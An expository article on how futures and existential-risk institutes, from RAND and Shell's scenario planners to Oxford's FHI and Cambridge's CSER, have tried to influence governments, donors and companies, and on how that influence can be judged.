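# How futures and existential-risk institutes influence policy through governments, donors and companies

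## Who the institutes are and what counts as influence

A future-oriented institute is a research body whose main subject is the long-term future or the large risks to it. Many study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Others specialise in foresight, the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions. Most do more than publish research. Their researchers brief ministers, advise donors and technology companies, and sometimes help write bills. It is hard to establish whether any of this changes what governments and companies do, partly because the people who know most about a given case usually have a stake in the answer.

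### Universities, think tanks and campaigners

James McGann, in *The Fifth Estate* (2016), defined think tanks as organisations that produce policy-oriented research, analysis and advice to help policymakers and the public make informed decisions. Nearly every future-oriented institute fits this definition. The important differences are who employs the researchers, who pays them, and how committed they are to a particular outcome.

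University centres, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge or the former Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, belong to a larger academic body. Melnick, in *University Policy Centers and Institutes*, described such centres as a cross between a think tank and an academic unit that provides public service. They use the university's name, but their staff also work within its career system, which rewards journal articles far more reliably than productive meetings with civil servants.

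Independent think tanks have their own boards and raise their own money. In *Hybrid Intellectuals*, Medvetz traced the present meaning of "think tank" to government contract institutes such as the RAND Corporation, the American defence research body. Kent Weaver, in *The Changing World of Think Tanks* (1989), distinguished the "university without students", the contract researcher and the advocacy tank, and warned that each model has its tensions and that mixing them is difficult. Researchers who worry about existential risk from AI have mostly chosen the independent model. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they avoided academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

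Advocacy groups start from a demand and look for ways to win it. PauseAI, for example, campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. But a research institute can become something close to an advocacy group over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California began by doing technical research on AI safety and building up that field. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its staff explained that they had turned towards policy and communications from mid-2023 because they thought humanity was on course to build advanced AI without solving the safety problems first.

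### Partners and channels

The institutes deal with governments (including parliaments and international bodies), philanthropies and companies. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a 2021 guide from the Cambridge centre by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, gives a rough picture of the mix at one institute. Of the partners listed, 59% were public and international bodies, 23% civil society and 18% industry. Each partner counted once, however much work it involved. The list includes no grant-making foundations, which fits their different role, since donors mostly pay for the engagement.

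Governments want timely, usable help with problems whose consequences they cannot estimate themselves. In return, they offer access and the chance to see an idea become policy. Philanthropies want results, increasingly ones they can see, and may also want advice on where else to give. Companies have asked for help with corporate strategy, ethics committees and research plans, and the Cambridge list includes OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and the insurance market Lloyd's of London. Being associated with independent scholars can also improve a company's reputation, whether or not it follows their advice. Rios Rojas and colleagues acknowledged that researchers are attracted by contacts, a stronger institutional brand, consultancy income, future jobs and the chance to check which research questions matter outside the university.

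A channel of influence is the route by which an institute's work reaches a decision-maker. Six recur:

- Commissioned research: a partner asks for a study or a method that fits its needs, such as a system for scanning emerging technologies.
- Evidence to committees: researchers answer a call from a parliament or agency, and then its follow-up questions.
- Secondments: a researcher works inside a government body for a limited time, whoever pays the salary.
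- Private workshops: officials and experts talk under a rule that lets them repeat remarks but not name the speaker.
- Help with drafting: researchers supply or revise the text of a bill, a treaty proposal or a code of practice.
- Public statements: open letters, reports and interviews press decision-makers from outside.

### When experts get a hearing

Two ideas from political science, the policy window and the policy entrepreneur, explain why the same advice can be ignored one year and become law in another. John Kingdon set out the idea of the policy window in 1984. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his theory in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describing policymaking as three largely independent streams. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for attention. The policy stream holds the ideas and solutions that specialists develop inside and outside government.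 The political stream holds whatever affects politicians' willingness to act, such as the national mood. Occasionally a window opens, and someone can join the three streams. Kingdon called the people who spend time, energy and money on doing this policy entrepreneurs.

Attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) pointed out, so a solution may have to exist before the problem becomes prominent. Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. An institute that spends ten years on pandemic preparedness without visible results may be doing what the theory recommends. It may also be failing, and outsiders can't tell which until a pandemic arrives.

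One weakness of the framework for judging influence is that a window is easy to find once a law has passed. Scholars have also used the framework loosely. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the core texts, but only 334 of them set out to apply the theory. They also repeated an earlier review's complaint that analysts use the same terms but define them differently. Kingdon meant the framework to explain how issues get onto the agenda, which is well short of a decision. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes the two, and counts adoption as successful only when a government selects one idea from among its competitors and formally makes it policy. An institute that gets extinction risk debated in a parliament has influenced the agenda, but the debate alone does not count as adoption.

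The other idea is the epistemic community, which Peter Haas (1992) defined in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about that domain. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for weighing evidence, and a common policy aim. They gain influence when officials cannot tell what a decision will lead to. Officials then need an interpretation more than they need raw data, and they turn to people who can give one. The interpretation also conveys the experts' broader outlook, which can last long after the original question has gone if the experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats.

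The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a standard example, with American arms control experts as the community. Haas accepted, however, that the distribution of power among states still limits how much any network can achieve. One study in the same issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, suggested that expert agreement prevailed only in areas away from intense political activity.

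Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the idea to AI and took from the political scientist Mai'a Cross five conditions under which an epistemic community is more likely to persuade:

1. The issue is uncertain and politically salient.
2. The community has access to decision-makers and understands what they and other actors want.
3. The policy field is coherent, which means that respected numbers exist, that the issue involves technical systems, and that the community's aims fit existing institutional norms.
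4. The community tries to shape an early or technocratic phase of the process.
5. It is credible, and its coalition is more cohesive and surer of its aims than its competitors are.

Belfield, who worked at the Cambridge centre, judged that the AI community broadly met all five. That community included company engineers and academics as well as institute staff. Belfield predicted in the same paper that the advantage would shrink as the issue became less novel and more political, and as the terms of debate became harder to change.

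The list is useful, but its conditions are less firmly established than the numbering suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, condensed it from another scholar's survey of the literature, so the conditions summarise what various authors had argued, and Cross did not test them. In Cross's table, experts do better when an issue involves natural systems, such as the environment, than when it involves social ones. Belfield wrote "technical systems" where Cross had "natural", which suits AI much better. Under Cross's wording, AI is a doubtful case, since much of the worry concerns what companies, armies and voters will do with it. Existential risk also lacks the usual kind of respected numbers, because there are no past human extinctions to count.

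Cohesion also has benefits and drawbacks. Cross proposed that tightly knit communities persuade better because their agreement looks like a reasoned consensus. The AI safety community is certainly close-knit. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, described how it grew through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which drew on their study, noted that a relatively small group has outsized influence on policy and warned of an intellectual monoculture. If everyone in the group has learned from the same few people, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears to ministers.

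Some sceptics whom Cross reviewed think scholars have overstated experts' access to power, or suspect that experts follow their own professional interests. Others argue that experts end up bargaining like everybody else. Cross defended the concept but accepted that experts lose authority when their policy goals come from something other than their expertise, a condition that bears directly on these institutes.

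### Claims, traces and comparisons

Attribution means showing that a decision would have been different without the institute's work. The evidence comes in three grades.

An institute's own claims, including the testimonials it collects, are the weakest evidence of influence. The Cambridge centre, for instance, told the UK's national research assessment that its work had led governments and AI businesses to pay more attention to existential risk. That may well be true, but the centre was seeking credit for impact. Testimonials come from other people, but the institute chooses whom to ask. Success stories about individuals also mislead. Martin (2025) noted that the researchers featured in them are unusual and often owe their access to a privileged social position, so their achievements are weak evidence of what engagement does for anyone else.

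Official documents provide better evidence of influence, as when a select committee cites a paper, a white paper repeats a recommendation, or a clause in a bill matches an earlier draft. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk*, Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues (2024) listed citations in government reports among the usual indicators of impact. Such traces prove that the work reached officials, but not that it affected their decisions, since officials can cite a study to support something they had already decided. Documents also miss much influence, because a conversation that changes a minister's mind may leave no record. Rios Rojas and colleagues conceded that success in this work is hard to track or credit.

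The strongest evidence is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The contributors to Haas's journal issue attempted this by tracking policymakers' beliefs over time and by comparing countries with and without active expert communities. Countries differ in many other ways, so the method leaves plenty of room for doubt, but most people attempt less. *What works to promote research-policy engagement?* (Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) found 1,923 activities at 513 organisations that aimed to bring research and policy together, and public evaluations for only 6% of the entries in its tally. Among formal requests for evidence, a category that includes submissions to parliamentary committees, 2 out of 174 had public evaluations. *The Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) programme in England* (Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver, 2025) still found little evidence on what works,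 how, or for whom.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experimental studies with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities for *How Research Affects Policy*. In one, 764 officials, mostly mayors, could spend part of an experimental budget to learn the results of research on early-childhood programmes. They gave up the equivalent of about $36 on average and moved their own estimates towards the results, although about a quarter did not change theirs.

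The other study measured what municipalities went on to do. In late 2016, the mayors of 1,818 municipalities attended a convention in Brasília. The researchers picked 881 of the mayors at random and invited them to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap policy that had worked in earlier trials. The other 937 were not invited. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned town halls and asked whether they sent such letters.

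Only 37.9% of the invited mayors turned up, and mayors who choose to hear about tax research are probably not typical. So the team did not simply compare those who came with those who stayed away. They used the random invitation to isolate the effect of attending:

$$\text{effect of attending}=\frac{\text{adoption if invited}-\text{adoption if not invited}}{\text{attendance if invited}-\text{attendance if not invited}}$$

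Attendance raised adoption by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7% in the control group. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points. On these figures, the invitation alone raised adoption by about four points. The estimate was nearly the same using tax officials' answers as using mayors' answers, and the session had no effect on electronic procurement, which it had not covered. The effect is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

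The study by Hjort and colleagues shows that research findings can change what a government does without any lobbying, but this result does not carry over easily to existential risk. The researchers had chosen a policy that was inexpensive, simple and not obviously sensitive, and mayors heard about it from a host they trusted. The team could not rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well. Proposals to restrain AI development or biological research can place heavy burdens on people with the means to resist. Nobody can run repeated trials of whether such proposals prevent a catastrophe, or assign half the world's governments to a control group. For most of the institutes' work, the best evidence anyone can hope for is a dated record of what officials intended beforehand, what the institute proposed, what the officials then did, and who else was proposing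 the same thing.

### What influence can cost

The routes to influence also carry risks. Capture occurs when a funder, client or regulated company sways the judgement of an institute or government in its own interest, and the closer the working relationship, the harder it is for outsiders to tell capture from cooperation. Separately, an institute that depends on one donor can lose its staff when that donor changes course, even if the donor never interfered with its work. Universities offer only partial protection. Gonzalez Hernando and Williams (2018), writing on the link between funding and research, treated university departments and think tanks together because traditional sources of money for both had come under pressure.

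Premature proposals follow almost directly from Kingdon's theory. If people with a proposal ready are more likely to succeed when a policy window opens, researchers have a reason to complete their proposals before finishing the research.

Institutes can lose credibility more slowly. Troy (2011) warned that as think tanks become more political, they risk becoming more conventional and less valuable, adding to the echo chamber instead of producing new ideas. The remaining risk is political backlash, which may come from the public as well as from opponents in office, because experts who frighten the public can't control how it reacts. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that a technical community focused on existential risk had sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action.

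## Early futures institutes and their clients, 1948–2004

RAND began with one client, the US Army, which set up Project RAND in December 1945 under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company so that scientists would keep working on military problems after the war. Its first report, in May 1946, was about artificial satellites. According to *RAND Corporation*, a short history from INFORMS, the American operations research society, the Air Force's chief of staff agreed in February 1948 that RAND should leave Douglas and become a non-profit, and the new corporation was formed on 14 May.

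RAND needed working capital, which the Ford Foundation supplied. Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation* describes an interest-free loan of $1 million plus a guarantee on a bank loan, while Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* seems to count the two together as $1 million. Ford enlarged the loan in 1952 so that RAND could diversify. The foundation's money made RAND independent of an aircraft manufacturer and gave it some choice of subject, but RAND still depended on the Air Force, whose contracts paid for most of the research.

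### From one client to many

By the mid-1960s this arrangement was in trouble. In *The Future of the World*, Jenny Andersson (2018), a historian of futures research, drew on RAND's archives to describe how changes in American defence strategy left RAND short of a role just as its military work became controversial. Olaf Helmer, a RAND mathematician, proposed in 1965 that RAND apply its techniques to cities, education and pollution. RAND did move into urban and social policy, but some of its best-known people left and sold its methods elsewhere.

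Herman Kahn, RAND's most famous nuclear strategist, had already left RAND. He founded the Hudson Institute outside New York in 1961 with Max Singer and Oscar Ruebhausen. According to Hudson Institute's *History & Values*, the institute later turned to social and economic subjects because military research budgets were falling. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, wrote that Kahn set up Hudson to sell RAND's methods to corporations, and that the oil company Royal Dutch Shell was one of the first buyers.

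Many companies could use the same set of futures, which gave Hudson's corporate programme a commercial advantage over a commissioned study. Andersson's later article, *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), describes a project in which some of the world's largest multinationals explored possible business environments. Its two main worlds were a "standard" one, in which free trade and markets brought harmony, and a "world of internal contradictions", in which protectionism and government direction brought growing tension. Hudson was still issuing projections of this kind when Kahn and Martel wrote *Hudson Standard World # 1* (1974) for its Corporate Environment Program. Even so, the institute ran short of money in the 1970s as other think tanks competed for government grants. It turned to companies such as IBM and Mobil, according to the encyclopedia entry *Hudson Institute*.

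Helmer and Theodore Gordon, an aerospace consultant, created the Institute for the Future with money from Ford and the National Science Foundation, the US government's research funder. The institute also sold its services to companies. Andersson dates its founding to 1966, though the institute counts its history from 1968. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, which the former Danish finance minister Thorkil Kristensen founded in 1969, relied on member organisations, both companies and public bodies. Membership makes it harder for any one client to dictate a result, but the institute must still choose subjects that enough members will keep paying to hear about.

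### Delphi, or how to sell a consensus

The Institute for the Future's main product was Delphi, a procedure for turning expert opinion into numbers. Helmer and his colleague Nicholas Rescher had begun at RAND in 1946 with panels that guessed which American cities the Soviet Union would attack first, a question no experiment could answer. In a paper on the "inexact sciences", they argued that every science relies on judgement at some point, and that researchers who can't observe the future can still observe what experts say about it and process those statements systematically.

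A typical Delphi works like this:

1. The organiser puts the same question to each panellist separately, usually one with a number or a date as its answer.
2. The organiser calculates the median and the quartiles, which mark off roughly the middle half of the answers.
3. Panellists see these figures and may revise their answers. Those far from the median often give reasons, which the organiser passes on without names.
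4. The organiser repeats the exercise until the answers stop moving much.

Suppose an aluminium company asks seven experts in 1966 when a new material will take a tenth of its market. With seven answers, the quartiles are the second-lowest and the second-highest. The figures here are invented:

| Round | Answers | Median | Quartiles | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1975, 1978, 1980, 1985, 1990, 2000, 2020 | 1985 | 1978–2000 | 22 years |
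| 2 | 1978, 1980, 1982, 1985, 1988, 1992, 2010 | 1985 | 1980–1992 | 12 years |
| 3 | 1980, 1982, 1984, 1985, 1987, 1990, 2010 | 1985 | 1982–1990 | 8 years |

The narrowing spread looks like progress to the client, who cannot tell from it alone whether the forecast has become more accurate. Suppose the material actually reaches that share in 1998. That year was within the first round's range but is outside the third's. The median was 13 years off in every round, so the panel has become more confident without becoming more accurate. The rounds can also improve the forecast. If the expert who said 2020 has a good reason, the others may move towards that date, and Helmer's colleague Norman Dalkey reported that the median moved towards the true answer more often than not.

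Clients bought Delphi partly because it gave them a figure, produced by a visible procedure, on subjects where they had only opinions, and partly because agreement is useful to an organisation whether or not it is correct. Helmer told RAND's management that the future could not be predicted and that Delphi's purpose was to improve decisions. He also wrote that large Delphi exercises could "be manipulated in order to obtain consensus". He counted an alarming forecast as a success if it prompted people to prevent what it described. That is reasonable, but it leaves clients with no easy way to find out whether a forecast was any good.

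Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND strategist, thought Delphi encouraged groupthink. The choice of panellists raised further doubts. Andersson found that 82 of the 100 participants in RAND's well-known 1964 study worked at RAND. The Institute for the Future's first big study forecast the values of the people of Middletown, Connecticut, but it included no Connecticut residents and had experienced forecasters play their parts. Helmer preferred social psychologists for forecasts about race relations because he expected the emotional involvement of the people concerned to bias their forecasts. Clients who bought such studies got orderly answers partly because the panels left out the people most likely to object to the questions.

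Helmer and Gordon adapted Delphi into a board game for Kaiser Aluminum, in which players changed the probability of events such as a big strike or a revolution in a supplier country. Kaiser gave the game to its managers for Christmas.

### Did scenarios change what Shell did?

Scenario planners present several plausible accounts of how the world might develop, called scenarios, without saying which is most likely. Shell is the example later practitioners cite most. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, reported a US government estimate that 85% of the scenario studies surveyed derived from Shell's process.

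In 1965 Shell introduced a computer-based system for planning six years ahead, largely on the assumption that existing trends would continue. That year it also gave an executive called Ted Newland a small office in London and told him to think about the future. Newland and Pierre Wack, a planner from Shell's French company, took part in Hudson's corporate exercise in 1967 and adapted what they learned.

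Wack's first attempt combined two uncertainties about the French market, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil rules. This produced four scenarios, which he thought did not help with any decision. The global set of 1971 had the same defect, and Wack (1985) admitted in *Scenarios* that Shell's top managers could take no action on it.

He concluded that planners had to separate what was uncertain from what was already bound to happen. His example was heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin, after which planners can predict roughly when the flood will reach the cities downstream. For oil, this meant studying what each producer country would want. Under every scenario, Iran's reserves would soon be shrinking relative to its production, so Iran would have reason to stop expanding output and push for higher prices. Demand forecasts that assumed ever more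 Middle Eastern oil therefore depended on increases in output that the producers would not allow.

In October 1973 Arab producers cut oil supplies, and prices rose about fourfold. In a publication marking four decades of scenario planning, Shell (2013) said its 1973 scenarios had first established its reputation for the practice. According to the more cautious account in the introduction to Wack's article, management was prepared for the crisis, "if not the timing".

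Shell's written scenarios also underestimated the size of the rise. Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, wrote in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the highest scenario of January 1973 had oil at only $6.15 a barrel. He recalled having privately guessed $10 to $12.

Some evidence suggests that scenarios changed decisions. Jimmy Davidson, then head of planning, remembered that Newland's work led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. The clearest example is the half share Shell took in the reactor business General Atomic in 1973, which was a bad investment. Jefferson called it costly, and Shell sold its share in 1981 after concluding that it could not build the reactors profitably. Jefferson also said that he used scenario work in the mid-1970s to persuade Shell's chemicals planners that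 an apparent recovery was only customers restocking.

Nearly all of this comes from people who worked on the scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell planner and a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran, so their account is detailed but not very detached. They still reported that the scenario operation nearly closed at least three times and that top management largely ignored it in the 1980s. The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubted that Wack's scenarios affected operations at all, but Turnbull, who read Wack's papers, thought the scenarios did. The most defensible conclusion is that the scenarios influenced some investments in the 1970s. Nobody has shown that they made Shell do better than good conventional analysis would have, and BP had also foreseen supply constraints in 1967.

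The scenarios also reached the British government. In autumn 1971 David Barran, a Shell chairman, warned the prime minister, Edward Heath, of a coming energy crisis. Victor Rothschild gave Heath the same warning. He had recently retired as Shell's research director and now ran the Central Policy Review Staff, the government's internal think tank. But the Treasury and the trade department expected oil prices to fall. Heath shelved Rothschild's first briefing because he thought it would confuse ministers, but later let him produce a full energy report. It appeared in May 1973 with three scenarios, and in the worst one oil reached $9 a barrel. Ian Read, a Shell employee on secondment, then wrote the Review Staff's study of energy conservation.

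Turnbull argued that Shell wanted consumer countries to save oil because this would weaken the producers and make nationalisation less tempting. The dated memos show Shell's ideas entering Whitehall through its current and former staff, but they show much less about the results. BP had given Heath a similar warning, and Rothschild had picked up ideas on conservation in the United States. When Davidson came to brief officials in December 1973, the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk. Read's first draft concluded that conservation offered "no solution to the immediate crisis". Turnbull thought the longer-term effect came from the argument that market prices would save energy, which later helped to justify privatisation. This is plausible, although privatisation had many other supporters.

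### The Limits to Growth goes to the public

The Club of Rome, a private circle of industrialists, scientists and officials, wanted to influence governments without waiting for one to become its client. It asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to model the world's future, and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for the work. In 1972 the Club published the results as *The Limits to Growth*, a short book for general readers.

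The team's computer model, World3, linked population, industrial output, food, resources and pollution through feedback loops, many of them with delays. For instance, industry uses up resources, and as they run down, extracting more takes capital away from other uses. In the standard run, which assumed no major change in policy, growth ended in collapse during the twenty-first century.

A piece of arithmetic explains much of the book's force. If reserves would last $s$ years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate $r$, they actually last

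$$t=\frac{\ln(1+rs)}{r}$$

years. At 3% growth, a hundred-year reserve lasts 46 years. Finding five times as much extends that only to 92. But the result depends heavily on the growth rate. If use instead fell by 1% a year, the same hundred-year reserve would never quite run out.

Much of the dispute that followed concerned that dependence. In 1973, researchers at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit objected that the model treated the world as one unit, was based on thin data, and underrated technical progress and the effect of prices. They found that steady improvements in resource supply and pollution control could postpone the collapse. The MIT team replied that they had studied tendencies rather than made a forecast, and that nobody could assume technology would always arrive in time. The critics were right that the collapse depended on the assumptions, but their own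 more hopeful runs depended on assumptions just as much.

British officials had independently raised a similar objection. Heath encouraged a committee on world trends, which he hoped would build a British version of World3. At its first meeting, in July 1972, Dennis Lyons argued that the model left out stabilising forces such as rising prices, and by October the committee was proposing extra feedback loops to represent them. According to Turnbull, officials took the book seriously enough to want their own model, and then wanted one that would produce a different result. The Club had persuaded the government to consider limits to growth, but not to adopt its conclusion.

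Companies and their advisers also responded to *The Limits to Growth*. Kahn's institute published *The Next 200 Years*, which predicted that innovation would probably raise living standards around the world. At Shell, Wack read *The Limits to Growth* before it was published. According to *Ghost in a Shell*, the company used its scenarios partly to picture a future beyond limits, at a time when oil producers were also calling their oil a limited resource that deserved a higher price.

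### Foresight inside legislatures

Legislators tried to build some of this capacity themselves. In 1974 the US House of Representatives changed its rules to require most standing committees to carry out futures research and forecasting in their own fields, though the rule could not make busy members use the findings. Two years later a group of members formed the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future to bring in speakers and circulate material.

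The Office of Technology Assessment was a more substantial body. Congress created it by a law of 1972, with a professional staff and a board that had equal numbers from each party and each chamber. Committees asked for studies, and the office usually set out policy options without recommending one. This protected it from the charge of pushing a policy, but it also meant that few politicians had won a political fight with its help. In 1995 a new Republican majority, looking for savings in Congress's own budget, withdrew the office's funding and it closed. Because Congress had been its client, the office had not needed to sell its work to companies, but it had no other client to turn to when the funding ended.

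Finland's parliament set up a temporary Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its members are MPs, and its main formal task has been to respond to the report on the future that the government submits each term. This gives foresight a regular place in parliamentary business, whereas an outside institute has to seek parliament's attention each time. The committee's influence on policy is harder to establish, since it mostly comments on the government's plans and rarely handles legislation.

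### How clients shaped the questions

The early institutes sometimes contradicted their clients. Wack's team spent years telling oil executives that their growth forecasts were wrong. Clients had more effect on what the institutes treated as a problem. Studies of the future for the Air Force dealt largely with Soviet capabilities. Hudson's corporate scenarios presented a world in which governments took charge as the bad outcome, and *Ghost in a Shell* traces the same contrast through Shell's scenarios into the 1990s.

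Futurists had been describing the multinational as a force for world peace, and business lobbies took up this theme in their campaign against the Burke-Hartke bill of 1971, which would have taxed American multinationals more heavily and restricted imports (Benke 2024, *Domestic in Every Place, Foreign in None*). Kahn told the National Association of Manufacturers' 1969 conference that companies would take over some functions of government, and an internal memo reported that his talk drew more praise than any other part of the event. The bill never passed, but the lobbies would have fought it without futurists too, so Benke's evidence is more useful for understanding their arguments than for explaining why they won.

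Selling to executives also changed how institutes and planners worked. After Shell's managers lost interest in the 1980s, the scenario team began to interview them about their concerns. One team leader spent six months on more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each. Wilkinson and Kupers considered this a success, because leaders afterwards seldom dismissed scenarios as irrelevant. They were probably right, but the approach also meant that a concern was less likely to enter the scenarios if no executive shared it.

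Shell's scenario archive, as *Ghost in a Shell* describes it, contains almost nothing on the effects of burning fossil fuels until the late 1980s, although the scientist James Lovelock had written a high-pollution scenario for the company in 1966. Shell's planners discussed solar power throughout the 1970s, mainly because they worried about the cost and reliability of oil. A 1979 planning document on large industrial projects discussed how to calm local opposition but gave little attention to the damage people were objecting to. The archive does not show that Shell used scenarios to cast doubt on climate science, and Andersson did not claim that it did. Jefferson dated the company's first greenhouse study to April 1986. By then Shell's chairman, Lo van Wachem, had told the scenario team to consider what environmental concerns might mean for the energy business.

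## First work with donors, insurers and ministries, 2005–2017

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. James Martin, a British writer and consultant on computing, funded it through the school he had just endowed at the university, later renamed the Oxford Martin School. Martin believed that this century would make or break civilisation, and he argued for the institute in person when he visited Oxford. Ordinary academic funders would probably have turned it down. Sandberg, one of FHI's researchers, wrote in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that such funders prefer research with a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI had neither.

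The School asked FHI to look for long-term problems that cut across the subjects of its other institutes. Under the School's director, Ian Goldin, researchers had to answer the "so what?" question of how their work could change the world, and the School supported policy outreach for those who could. RAND had started with a client, but FHI started with a patron and had to find people who might use its work.

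FHI received Martin's money through the School: £1.3m between 2006 and 2012, then £1.2m for 2012–2014 from a programme on future technology. According to Sandberg, 60% of FHI's funding for 2005–2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares can't be complete, because FHI also worked on an EU-funded project about human enhancement, and its researchers won $1.8m in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. They still show that FHI depended heavily on Martin's money.

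For its first few years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Sandberg quotes a complaint from those years that, without enough private money, the institute had to chase academic grants, and that private donors might then hold the resulting papers against it. FHI received much larger grants from 2017 onward, and Oxford closed it in 2024.

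In November 2012, the philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up a similar centre at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became its first executive director. Sandberg called FHI and CSER siblings.

### The 2008 workshop

FHI's first organised attempt to advise the British government was a one-day workshop on 21 July 2008, just after a three-day academic conference on global catastrophic risks. FHI and the Policy Foresight Programme, run by the former diplomat Sir Crispin Tickell, brought researchers and policymakers together at the School. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell 2008) lists 28 participants, including James Martin and Goldin. Only two were British government officials, and both were speakers.

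John Tesh, from the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, described the National Risk Register, which the government was about to publish. His office had asked roughly 100 people around government which risks belonged in it, and had then got them to agree on how likely and how harmful each was over the next five years. A participant objected that some of the greatest risks might not arrive for 15 years or more, but that society had to start preparing for them now. Tesh replied that his office was free to look further ahead, but that five years was enough to anticipate most of the common risks. This was a sensible answer for an office that the government had created after floods, a fuel strike and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, but it gave FHI little to work with, because the risks FHI cared about were neither common nor likely within five years.

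Dan Hamza-Goodacre, from the environment department, had an easier case for the long term. His unit worked on adapting to climate change, and could argue that building for a hotter climate now was cheaper than refitting the same buildings later. But he said the case for spending on events 50 years away was under discussion.

The workshop produced six recommendations. Participants wanted the government to fund more research on the worst catastrophes that could happen in the next 10 to 50 years, to plan for several striking at once, and to do more against the spread of highly enriched uranium. William Potter, a non-proliferation specialist, had complained that Britain was "unacceptably silent" on uranium. Participants also wanted officials to assess catastrophic risks with better forecasting methods, including prediction markets and Delphi, the procedure Helmer had developed at RAND. They also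 called for an international process to assess the risks of biotechnology that could help someone make weapons.

Tickell's record is good evidence of what the researchers proposed and which officials heard it, but it contains no commitment by either official to act on any of the proposals.

### Why insurers that share a model can fail together

Amlin, a London insurer that also sold reinsurance (insurance for insurers), asked FHI about the few mathematical models of catastrophe on which most of the industry relied. It wanted to know whether this shared reliance could endanger the whole market, in the way that banks had been brought down in 2007 and 2008. Amlin paid £0.9m for the work. Sandberg dated it to 2013–2016 and believed it was the first collaboration with industry in the history of Oxford's philosophy department, but the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic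 risk in insurance models* (2015) dates the start of the joint work to the beginning of 2014.

The company, later called MS Amlin, gave the 2008 financial crisis as its motive, saying the crisis had shown the danger of relying too heavily on models. JB Crozet, its head of underwriting modelling, told the trade magazine Leader's Edge (2015) that when the models of subprime mortgages proved wrong, "the whole market went at the same time".

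A catastrophe model turns a list of insured property into a range of possible losses:

1. The insurer enters what it covers, including addresses, sums insured and the deductibles that customers pay themselves.
2. The model simulates a large number of possible storms, floods or earthquakes.
3. For each event, formulas known as damage functions convert the strength of the wind or water into damage, and the terms of the policies convert damage into claims.
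4. The total claims from all these events give the chance that losses will exceed any particular amount. Insurers pay special attention to the 1-in-200 loss, which they expect to exceed in only 0.5% of years, because it helps determine how much capital they must hold.

Building such a model is expensive, so most insurers license one. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) quoted the Bermuda Monetary Authority's judgement that three vendors "practically control the entire catastrophe modelling sector". In the Authority's surveys, the share of insurers and reinsurers using only one vendor's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017. Regulation seems to have encouraged this. Under the EU's Solvency II rules, supervisors must approve the model an insurer uses to set its capital, and a familiar model is easier to get approved. A familiar model is also safer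 for the managers who choose it, because they can say that everybody else made the same choice.

An error in a widely used model leads all its users to underestimate the same losses at the same time. The 2011 floods in Thailand exposed such a gap in catastrophe models, which did not count claims for a company's losses when its suppliers shut down. Many factories stood on former rice fields, and the flooding stopped production that companies elsewhere depended on. Lloyd's of London estimated its liability for the floods at £1.4 billion.

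To illustrate the effect of sharing, suppose ten insurers each hold £100m against a severe storm because their models predict a loss of that size. Each model has a 10% chance of being badly flawed, in which case the true loss is £150m. When the storm comes, an insurer with a flawed model fails and leaves £50m of claims unpaid.

If all ten use the same model, there is a 10% chance that all of them fail and a 90% chance that none do. If they use ten independent models, the chance that exactly $k$ insurers fail is

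$$P(k)=\binom{10}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{10-k}$$

| | One shared model | Ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Average unpaid claims | £50m | £50m |
| Chance that nobody fails | 90% | 35% |
| Chance that at least five fail | 10% | 0.16% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

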